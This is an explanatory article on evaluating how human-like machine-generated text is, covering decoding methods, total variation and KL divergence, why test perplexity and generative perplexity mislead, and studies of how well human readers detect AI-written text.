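# Telling human-written from machine-generated text: why evaluation moved from single texts to whole distributions

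## What does it mean for machine text to be indistinguishable from human text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Text from such a model is indistinguishable from human text, in the strict sense, if no judge can do better than chance at telling which of the two sources a passage came from, even a judge who knows exactly how often people and the model would each write that passage. This standard is much harder to meet than fooling an ordinary reader, who can be unable to tell the source of text that the fully informed judge would identify correctly four times out of five. A small example further down shows how this can happen.

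### From probabilities to text

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one of these words, adds it to the passage and runs the model again for the next set of probabilities. The rule for picking the word is called the decoding method.

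Plain sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so it picks "that" about 8% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "all". Temperature sampling adjusts the probabilities before picking. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p at 0.9, that group is "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92, so "that" can't be picked.

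The decoding method can greatly change the text a model produces. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, a decoding method that looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling from the same model produced a nonsensical passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

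So "does GPT-2 write like people?" has no answer until someone names a decoding method. The two together fix a probability for every possible passage: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, one after another, as the decoding method has reshaped them. That collection of probabilities is the model distribution, Q. (For a chat assistant, the instructions that the developer silently puts ahead of the user's message also shape Q. Jurafsky and Martin put the length of these for one model, Claude Opus 4, at 1,700 words.)

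The human distribution, P, gives the probability that people write each possible text in a given setting, such as news reports, Reddit replies or continuations of a particular opening paragraph. P is an idealisation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different texts of just twenty tokens, and people will never write more than a tiny fraction of them. Researchers have only samples from P, the texts people happened to write, and don't know the probability of each text. For the model's distribution, Q, they can often compute the probability of any text they like. This difference causes much of the difficulty in measuring the gap between P and Q.

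### Three questions that get run together

Someone who asks whether machine text passes for human may want to know who wrote a particular text, whether the text is any good, or whether the model writes as people do. Answering the last question requires comparing the distribution of human text with the distribution of the model's text, which can't be done by looking at one text.

Readers can like machine text as much as human text, or more, even when a detector easily identifies it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. When the models worked from a prompt alone, Pangram, a commercial detector (a program that labels a single text as human-written or machine-generated), caught 97% of the machine excerpts. General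 readers still chose the machine excerpts for writing quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model, while readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human ones. The team then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. Pangram flagged only 3% of the resulting excerpts, and both groups of readers preferred them to the human ones.

The two questions are loosely related. Among the trained readers, excerpts that Pangram scored as more machine-like also did worse. In other data, the link nearly disappears. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) compared quality ratings of 300 texts with the probability of machine origin given by its simple classifiers, and found a correlation of 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. The decoding setting that was hardest to detect used contrastive search, but text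 from that method had an average quality rating of 2.30 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text.

Pleasing readers and passing a detector don't show that a model writes as people do. If a model produced the same excellent short story every time someone asked for fiction, readers would love the story, and a detector that had never seen it might well classify it as human. But people write many different stories, so the model's output as a whole would look nothing like human fiction.

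### Quality error and coverage error

A model can fail to match people in two ways. It makes a quality error when it produces text that people would hardly ever write, like the Bolivian Cavalleros, and a coverage error when it rarely or never produces text that people write. The one-story model is an extreme case of mode collapse, a coverage error in which a model keeps producing a few similar texts.

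Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) call this pair Type I and Type II errors in *MAUVE*. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, call them a lack of fidelity and a lack of diversity, and show why the distinction matters in practice. They built several synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that scored about equally well on fidelity but differed in diversity. Models trained on the less diverse versions solved fewer held-out problems, though examining the synthetic problems one by one would not have revealed the lack of diversity.

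Decoding methods can also cause coverage errors by design. Top-k and nucleus sampling are designed to prevent quality errors by cutting off the long tail of improbable tokens, which is where gibberish comes from but also includes tokens that people use. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news through five open models, none newer than 2024, and counted how often the decoding method would have excluded the writer's actual next token. Top-k sampling excluded 18% of tokens at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 also excluded 8%. In a separate check on GPT-2 models, top-k sampling at k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words (nouns, verbs and the like) and 12% of those in function words such as "of" and "the". The models gave the excluded tokens a positive probability, but the decoding method made them impossible to generate.

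### A world with four sentences

The standard measures of distance between P and Q are easiest to understand through an example in which people only ever write four sentences, A, B, C and D. People write A with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The model always writes A.

**Total variation distance.** This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of texts. Here the set containing only A does the job: the model writes A with probability 1 and people with probability 0.4, so the distance is 0.6. An equivalent recipe is to add up the absolute differences over all texts and halve the result:

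$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| = \frac{1}{2}(0.6+0.2+0.2+0.2) = 0.6$$

The factor of 1/2 is needed because P and Q each sum to 1. The model's total excess probability on some texts therefore equals its total shortfall on the others, and the sum without the factor counts this amount twice. Total variation ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when no text has nonzero probability under both.

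**The optimal discriminator.** Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, takes a text from P on heads and from Q on tails, and shows it to a judge who knows both distributions. The judge's best policy is to answer "human" when P(y) is larger than Q(y), and "machine" otherwise. This judge is the optimal discriminator. For any given text y, it goes wrong only when the less likely source produced that text, which happens with probability ½ min(P(y), Q(y)). Now add this up over all texts. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so

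$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \min(P(y),Q(y)) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|\right) = \frac{1-TV}{2}$$

In the four-sentence world, the judge answers "machine" to A and "human" to everything else. The judge is wrong only when a person wrote A, which happens with probability ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, matching the error rate from the formula.

Twice this error is 1 − TV, a convenient similarity score: 0 for distributions with nothing in common, 1 for identical ones. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, took it as the ideal that their metric HUSE tries to estimate. (A footnote in their paper leaves out the half when it defines total variation. That can't be right, since the unhalved sum in the four-sentence world is 1.2, and the judge would then be wrong minus 10% of the time. The proof in their appendix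 has the half.)

The judge's advantage comes entirely from knowing Q. A reader who knows how people write but knows nothing about the model sees A as an ordinary sentence and has no grounds to call it machine text. Such a reader answers "human" every time and is wrong half the time, just as they would be against a model that matched people perfectly. Hashimoto and colleagues make this argument with a set of equally likely sentences. Any real judge errs at least as often as the optimal one, so a judge who can tell the sources apart proves that they differ, but failure is only weak evidence that they are alike, because the judge may be a poor one.

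Most detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses the cutoff. The usual summary of their performance is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5. In the four-sentence world, the best possible score is high for A and low for the rest. The machine text is always A. The human text is something else 60% of the time, and the detector then ranks the two texts correctly. The other 40% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. In general, the best possible score has an AUROC of at least (1 + TV)/2. As with judges, though, an AUROC of 0.5 for one particular detector doesn't show that P and Q are close.

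**KL divergence.** Total variation measures how much probability is in the wrong place. It doesn't say whether the model is writing rubbish or leaving things out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence comes in two directions, and these do respond differently to the two errors:

$$KL(Q|P)=\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} \qquad KL(P|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL(P|Q) can be read as the average extra length per text when human text is stored using the most compact code for the model's text instead of one made for human text. Because the average is over what people write, KL(P|Q) becomes large when people write things that the model hardly ever produces, which is coverage error. KL(Q|P) averages over the model's text, so it becomes large when the model produces things that people hardly ever write, which is quality error. Pillutla and colleagues match the two directions to these errors.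 *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) also does so, estimating both directions with compression programs and labeling them "coverage mismatch" and "fidelity mismatch".

In the four-sentence world, KL(Q|P) is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 with natural logarithms. KL(P|Q) is infinite, because people write B but the model gives it zero probability.

A second model writes exactly as people do four times out of five, producing A, B, C and D in the right proportions, but one time in five it produces gibberish that no person would write.

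| | Always writes A | Gibberish one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Error of the optimal discriminator | 20% | 40% |
| Best possible AUROC | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| KL(Q\|P), over the model's text | 0.92 | infinite |
| KL(P\|Q), over human text | infinite | 0.22 |

A person who read ten outputs from each model would very likely pick the second as the broken one, yet total variation puts the second much closer to human text. The two directions of KL divergence indicate what is wrong with each model, but only roughly. Every sentence the first model writes is one a person might write, so in the everyday sense its quality is flawless. Its KL(Q|P) is still 0.92, because it writes A far more often than people do. KL(Q|P) is a stand-in for quality error that also rises when a model overuses good text.

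The infinite values of KL divergence are a bigger problem. If a model matched human writing except for one sentence in a million, which it could never produce, the total variation distance would be about a millionth, but KL(P|Q) would be infinite. Pillutla and colleagues point out that P and Q often don't cover the same texts in practice, so their metric, MAUVE, compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, which gives a nonzero probability to every text that is possible under either one.

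The exclusion rates above also make total variation hard to use on real text. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 rules out about 8% of the tokens that people choose. If those exclusions were independent, a human passage of fifty tokens would contain no excluded tokens with probability 0.92^50, or roughly 1.5%. The model could not produce the other 98.5% of human passages, so total variation would be at least 0.985, and the optimal discriminator would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The exclusions are not independent (they probably cluster in difficult passages), so the true figure will be less extreme. Still, over any decent length, a model with a truncating decoding method is almost bound to fail the strict test, even when its text reads well. Strict indistinguishability is a good definition, but practical metrics have to compare something coarser than exact strings of tokens.

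### Why a reference answer is no help

For a long time the field could mostly do without any of this. In translation or summarisation, the input largely determines the output, so an evaluator can compare the system's text with a person's text for the same input. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all work roughly this way, by counting the words and short phrases that the output shares with one or more human references. Holtzman and colleagues call tasks like translation directed generation and contrast them with open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, where the opening leaves a great deal of freedom about what comes next. Once models like GPT-2 could produce passable stories and articles, researchers wanted to evaluate open-ended text, which has no one right answer to compare it with. Garcés Arias (2026), in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*,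 also attributes the limits of overlap scores to the fact that one prompt has many acceptable continuations.

The four-sentence world shows that scoring against references is biased as well as noisy. If a model gets a point for matching one human reference drawn at random, a perfect model, with Q equal to P, scores 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28 on average, while a model that always writes A scores 0.40. With four references and a point for matching any of them, the perfect model still scores lower, at 0.70 against 0.87. BLEU gives partial credit for shared phrases, so real scores would differ, but it creates a similar incentive to write the most common thing, since that is most likely to match an unknown reference.

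Comparing Q with P removes that incentive, since a model can reach a distance of zero only by writing everything that people write, as often as they write it. It also changes the goal to human-likeness. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a surrogate for coherence, fluency and creativity, which people want from open-ended text but which are hard to define mathematically. How good a surrogate it is depends on which feature of human text is measured. Garcés Arias scored 250 machine continuations of news and encyclopedia passages by how closely they resembled human texts, and compared the scores with readers' ratings of quality. The correlation with the ratings was 0.54 for resemblance in how much a text repeats itself, from beginning to end, but only 0.15 for resemblance in how predictable it is.

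## Why does perplexity not answer the question?

Perplexity, the standard score for language models, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Researchers use it in two ways. Test perplexity measures how badly the model under test predicts human text. It tracks one direction of the gap between P and Q, but it doesn't use any text the model writes. Generative perplexity measures how badly a second, fixed model predicts the text that the model under test writes, but a program can get the best possible score by writing the same text every time.

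### What test perplexity measures

Take human text that the model did not see in training, and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, then take the exponential of the average. For texts of L tokens, that is

$$\text{test perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y)\right)$$

In practice, researchers estimate the sum over P by averaging over a sample of human texts. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for GPT-2 Large on web pages, which means that, on average, the model predicted each token about as well as someone guessing among twelve equally likely candidates.

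Since log Q(y) equals log P(y) minus log(P(y)/Q(y)), the sum splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y) + \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = H(P) + KL(P|Q)$$

H(P) is the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. It is the same for every model tested on the same texts, split into the same tokens, so a model with lower test perplexity than another must also have a lower KL(P|Q). Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, treat perplexity and KL(P|Q) as interchangeable for ranking models.

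Nobody knows the probabilities in P, but a sample of human text is enough to rank models by their divergence from P. The lowest possible score belongs to a model with Q equal to P, so the measure can't be gamed. But H(P) is also unknown, so although test perplexity can show that one model is closer to human text than another, it can't show how much of a score of 12 is due to the model's divergence from P.

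### What test perplexity leaves out

Researchers normally compute test perplexity from the model's raw next-token probabilities, before any decoding method has changed them. GPT-2 Large therefore gets the same score whether it repeats itself under beam search or rambles under plain sampling. With beam search, perplexity can't be computed after decoding either, because there is no modified next-token distribution to put into the formula. Pillutla and colleagues point out that GPT-2's text also drifts off topic as it gets longer, which no score of this kind can detect.

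A model's own writing can reveal a mismatch that is not visible in its test score. When Holtzman and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 Large by plain sampling and scored it with the same model, the perplexity was 22.73, against 12.38 for human text. If Q matched P, the two numbers would be equal. They attribute the gap to the model occasionally picking an improbable token, which leaves it with an odd context that makes its next predictions worse.

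Including the decoding method in Q can make the score infinite, because nucleus and top-k sampling rule out some tokens that people use, and a single one of these in the test set is enough. Pimentel and colleagues call this "perhaps too harsh a penalty" for a generator that is otherwise good. Adding a little probability to every token before scoring keeps the score finite. With that change, Pillutla and colleagues got 11.4 for plain sampling from GPT-2 XL and 13.7 for nucleus sampling, so plain sampling gets the better (lower) score, although their human raters preferred the nucleus text.

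Test perplexity heavily penalizes a model for giving real text too little probability, but barely penalizes it for generating bad text. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the classic demonstration, using image models. It mixes a good model with noise, so that 99% of the outputs are pure noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability the good model did, so the log-likelihood of an image falls by at most log 100, or 4.61. If a text model were mixed with noise in the same way, the log-likelihood of a 1,000-token text would fall by at most 0.0046 per token. A test perplexity of 20 would rise to at most 20.1, even though 99% of the model's outputs would be rubbish.

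Small faults at every step also barely raise perplexity. Suppose a model matched people except that it put 1% of its probability, at each token, on nonsense. Its test perplexity would rise by only 1%, but a 1,000-token text it generated would contain about ten nonsense tokens on average, and only about one such text in 23,000 would contain none.

Likelihood is still a useful measure, though not of output quality, and Theis and colleagues don't dismiss it. Their mixture of a good model and noise would still be good at filling in the missing part of a damaged picture, because the remaining part makes it nearly certain that the good model is the one to use. Likewise, a language model of this kind would continue a sensible prompt sensibly. Theis and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a lookup table of stored training images, which produces convincing pictures but assigns very low likelihood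 to new ones.

Averaging over tokens can also hide other errors. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models copying strings of zeros and ones. They proved, for a wide class of transformers (the usual architecture for language models), that if a model confidently copies one string at every length, it must copy some other long strings wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity. They then had Google's Gemma 3 4B copy strings of zeros and the same strings with a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities of the two kinds of string converged.

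Veličković and colleagues also show that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% sure has a perplexity of 2.0, while one that is right 80% of the time and always 80% sure gets a better score of 1.65. This is a problem for someone who wants correct answers, but less of one when the aim is to match a distribution, because a model that is nearly certain yet wrong one time in ten assigns very inaccurate probabilities.

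### Scoring the model's own text

Generative perplexity swaps the roles. The model under test writes some texts, and a fixed scoring model, R, predicts them token by token. R is usually GPT-2 Large. (Some detectors apply the same kind of score to single texts.) The formula and its decomposition look almost the same as before:

$$\text{generative perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_y Q(y)\log R(y)\right)$$

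$$-\sum_y Q(y)\log R(y) = H(Q) + KL(Q|R)$$

Generative perplexity replaces the fixed H(P) in test perplexity with H(Q), which measures how varied the model's own output is. A model can therefore lower its score by coming closer to R or by writing less varied text. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) show in *Generative Frontiers* that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by δ per token, the score shrinks by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.1 per token, which a slightly lower temperature might produce, improves generative perplexity by about 10% without bringing the model closer to R.

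A generator gets the best score by collapsing completely and writing only the text to which R assigns the highest probability. The quantity inside the exponential is the average of −log R(y) over the generated texts. An average can't be lower than its smallest entry, and the most probable text has the smallest −log R(y). A generator that copies R perfectly also writes less probable texts, so its score is worse.

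The four-sentence world, with each sentence counted as one token, is an extreme case of this. Let R equal P, so the scoring model is a perfect model of human writing.

| | Test perplexity | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Writes exactly as people do | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Always writes A | infinite | 2.5 |
| Gibberish one time in five | 4.7 | infinite |

Because lower generative perplexity counts as better, the model that always writes A ranks above human writing itself. The score improves with every step from human writing toward A, however small. A model that writes like people half the time and writes only A the other half scores 3.1.

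### The likeliest text is repetitive

In practice, greedy decoding and beam search both look for probable text. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens, then scored the results with the same model. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50 and beam-search text 1.48, far below the 12.38 of human text. But 74% of the greedy passages and 29% of the beam-search passages ended in a loop, with a phrase appearing at least three times in a row, compared with 0.3% of human passages.

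The most probable text can be untypical even under a perfect model, partly for a statistical reason that isn't specific to language. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never come up. Holtzman and colleagues also conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep using words that a reader couldn't have predicted.

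Neither point explains why the text repeats itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, GPT-2 gives a higher probability to another repeat. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes the repetition to the training objective, which leaves models assigning too much probability to repeats and frequent words. Penalizing these during training made text from greedy decoding and beam search less repetitive, which readers would notice, but test perplexity stayed about the same.

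Newer models still loop in some settings. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if a run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from, looped in 4%. Ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped.

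Pipis and colleagues take the gap between student and teacher as a sign of imperfect learning, and describe one way it could arise. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it does best in training by giving each one 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, which makes it the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it repeatedly.

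### Aiming for the human value

Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good decoding method should produce text with about the same generative perplexity as human text, rather than the lowest possible. They chose nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 partly because its perplexity, 13.13, was closest to the human value. Aiming for human perplexity removes the reward for full collapse, but a model can easily match it while producing a different distribution of text from humans. In the four-sentence world, a model that writes A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time scores exactly 3.8, the human value, without ever producing C or D.

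Pillutla and colleagues built a decoder to do the same thing with real text. It picks the first 15% of the tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, then chooses each remaining token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to the human level. The resulting text, which they describe as unintelligible, had a perplexity of 12.55 under GPT-2 Large, against 12.60 for human text. Nucleus sampling from GPT-2 XL, the best method by their own metric among those not designed to match human perplexity, scored 14.1 and so looked less human by perplexity.

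Distance from the human value also gave a misleading ranking of ordinary decoding methods in the same experiment. Greedy text from GPT-2 XL scored 1.3 and plainly sampled text 31.9, so the greedy text was nearer to the human value of 12.6, even though 86% of it ended in repetition. On a logarithmic scale the sampled text is nearer, because 31.9 is about two and a half times the human value and 1.3 is about a tenth of it. This dependence on scale makes the measure less trustworthy. The adversarial decoder comes closest to the human value on either scale.

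### Why diffusion models made it the standard

These results were public by 2021, but generative perplexity still became the usual metric for diffusion language models. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another, so the probability of a text is easy to compute. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or noise and fills in or revises many positions at once over a series of steps. Many different series of revisions can produce the same text, and finding its probability would require adding up the probabilities of all of them. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps, so in general nobody can compute the test perplexity of such a model exactly.

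Developers can often compute a lower bound on the log-probability instead. Pynadath and colleagues explain that this doesn't settle comparisons, because the gap between the bound and the true value depends on the model's design and is itself too hard to compute. A worse model may therefore have a better bound. The bound is also a poor guide to the quality of the samples if the program that generates them takes shortcuts. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives this as a reason for reporting generative perplexity as well.

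Generative perplexity needs only samples and one pass through GPT-2 Large. Researchers commonly train small diffusion models on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages used to train GPT-2, so GPT-2 is a plausible stand-in for the human distribution of such pages.

The field soon noticed the reward for repetition. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a case where the sampler drops tokens below a cutoff probability. As the cutoff rose, generative perplexity fell from around 90 to what the paper calls "suspiciously low values", and the samples became repetitive. Papers therefore began to report a second number, the entropy of the words within each sample. Count how often each token occurs in a text, turn the counts into proportions, and compute

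$$H_{\text{text}} = -\sum_w \hat{p}(w)\log \hat{p}(w)$$

Evaluators compute the entropy of each text, then average over the texts. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of 0. Most pages of OpenWebText have an entropy between about 5.2 and 5.7, according to Pynadath and colleagues.

Measuring entropy as well exposes the crudest failures, but the two numbers together still don't rank models reliably. Pynadath and colleagues found that small changes in temperature reversed the order of three diffusion models on generative perplexity, even though the models' entropies mostly stayed in or near the range of real text. They propose running each model at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy, so that models can be compared at equal entropy. On their plots, Duo won when they matched the typical entropy of human text, and CANDI won when they matched its perplexity. The comparison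 assumes that word entropy within a text ranks models in the same order as H(Q), the entropy over whole texts that appears in the decomposition.

### A list of common words beats a trained model

That assumption can fail completely. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong) presents four text generators that use only counts of common tokens and phrases, with no training.

- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common ones.
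- Mirror-k does this for the first half of the text and then copies that half.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency, and starts again from the top whenever it reaches the end.
- Phrase bank-m strings together five-token phrases, drawn at random from the m most common.

None of them produces anything a person would call writing. Periodic-400 begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and goes on like that. Here is how they compare with real text and some trained models on OpenWebText, with 1,024 texts from each source and up to 1,024 tokens per text:

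| | Generative perplexity | Word entropy within a text |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 |

Periodic-400 comes close to real text in perplexity and easily beats the autoregressive baseline, a conventional language model that had to learn English to score 35.3. With shorter lists, perplexity fell to between 4.7 and 7.1, far better than the score for real text, while word entropy stayed within the range of the trained models. On LM1B, a collection of news sentences, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text.

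The trick probably works because of the feedback effect that Holtzman and colleagues found. The first pass through the list must be very hard for GPT-2 to predict, but the list starts again after 400 tokens, and each token is easy to predict from there. If GPT-2 predicted the repeats with certainty, the first pass could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole text would still have a perplexity of 19.6. Shorter lists repeat more often in the same space, which fits their lower scores.

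The entropy check does not detect any of this because it uses only the word counts within one text. Periodic-400 uses 400 different tokens about equally often, so its entropy is close to log 400, or 5.99. That is higher than in real text, where "the" and the comma take up a large share, and higher entropy is usually counted as better. The check ignores word order. It also ignores that all 1,024 texts are identical, which makes H(Q), the entropy in the decomposition, zero.

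The same thing can happen with trained models. Among those trained on OpenWebText, a diffusion model called CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity, 19.3, and an unremarkable word entropy of 5.39. But its texts were much more alike than real texts are. Its score on Self-BLEU, which measures how many phrases a model's texts share with one another, was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text.

Subtracting an estimate of H(Q) would fix this, but Franca and Tong point out that H(Q) cannot feasibly be estimated for long texts. If all 1,024 samples are different, estimating entropy directly from their frequencies gives log 1,024, or about 6.9, whether the model can produce a few thousand texts or vastly more. By contrast, a source with a perplexity of 17 per token has an entropy of about 2,900 over a text of this length.

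A check that takes less computation measures how much the first token varies across all texts, then the second, and so on. It catches Periodic-400, which scores zero. It misses Mirror because each position in the copied half varies as much as before, even though the copying has halved the true entropy. When Franca and Tong divided generative perplexity by a factor for this position-wise entropy, Mirror scored better than every trained diffusion model in their comparison.

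Even a perfect estimate of H(Q) would leave only KL(Q|R), the divergence from GPT-2 Large. If GPT-2 Large were a flawless model of human text, the divergence in this direction would still increase only slightly when a model leaves out text that humans write. In the four-sentence world, a model that never writes D but keeps A, B and C in the right proportions has a KL(Q|P) of only 0.22, although its test perplexity is infinite.

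## How well can human readers tell, and what can they not see?

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell machine text from human text. Some editors and writers who work with language models every week are almost always right, at least as a group. But even an excellent reader can only judge the text on the page, so they can't detect coverage errors, which are kinds of human text that the model never writes. HUSE, a 2019 metric, tries to catch both coverage errors and flaws in the text itself by combining readers' ratings with the probabilities the model assigns.

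### Readers without practice

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 crowdworkers five passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The passages were stories, local news or recipes, cut off at about 100 words, and the machine text came from either GPT-2 XL or its much larger successor, GPT-3. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

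The readers' explanations help to account for this. They mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. They also disagreed about what the same clue meant, taking a spelling mistake as proof of either a person or a machine. Quick training made little difference. The best of three methods, a practice round of three passages with the answers explained, raised accuracy to 55%.

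Practice in a group may help more. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers were right about 50% of the time on 192-token passages, half of them human and half from GPT-2 Large. University students who had first gone through ten examples together were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them 85% or more. The students may also have tried harder than the crowdworkers, so the practice may not explain the whole difference.

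Studies from 2026 found similar results for the general public. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala et al., 2026) collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. They were right about 59% of the time and hardly improved as they went along. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants rated machine-written and human-written news fragments as about equally likely to be human. That result is weaker evidence, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written and none of the six models was newer than GPT-4o (2024).

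Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In another study, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell machine-written advice from advice written by experts.

### Readers who work with machine text

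*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found readers who do far better. The study took 150 articles from American newspapers, magazines and a news agency, and had models write another 150 from the same titles and subtitles. Readers judged them in five rounds of 60, without seeing the titles. GPT-4o wrote the machine articles for the first round, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for the second. GPT-4o wrote the third round's articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The last two rounds used o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model.

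In the first round, four people who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five people who regularly used models for writing and editing caught 93% and flagged fewer than 5% of the human articles. The first group was nearly as confident as the second. Across all five rounds, the second group's majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro that most of them took for human.

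For the final round, the team paid the five readers to write down the clues they relied on, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using it. The majority vote was still right on all 60. (Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o as instructions for spotting machine text, and it missed nearly all the articles in that round. Prompted models have since caught up: Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found the latest ones level with trained detectors.)

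Russell and colleagues recruited their readers more selectively than their paper's title suggests, since it implies that any frequent user can do this. One of their first five readers did very well, so they recruited ten more people with a similar background and tested them on five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the first round. Including the original reader, five of the eleven people with the right kind of experience qualified. The first-round scores partly reflect this selection, but the other 240 articles came after it, and one error in 240 is still a remarkable result.

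The vote also hides large differences between readers. One of the five caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written with the guidebook, because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another flagged 23% of the human articles in the last round as machine-generated. The five did so well together because they looked for different things, so an editor who relies on one such reader is more likely to be wrong than the group's result suggests.

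The readers had to explain every decision, and vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations. They had learned which words the models overuse ("testament", "crucial", "vibrant"), while the inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word. Sentence structure came up in 36%, where readers pointed to lists that always have three items and sentences built on "not only ... but also". About a quarter mentioned grammar, which is often too perfect in machine text. Readers also complained that every expert quoted in an article spoke in the same polished voice as the rest of the article. Some clues suggested a human author, such as the repeated use of "says", which journalists keep using where the models switch to "notes" and "explains".

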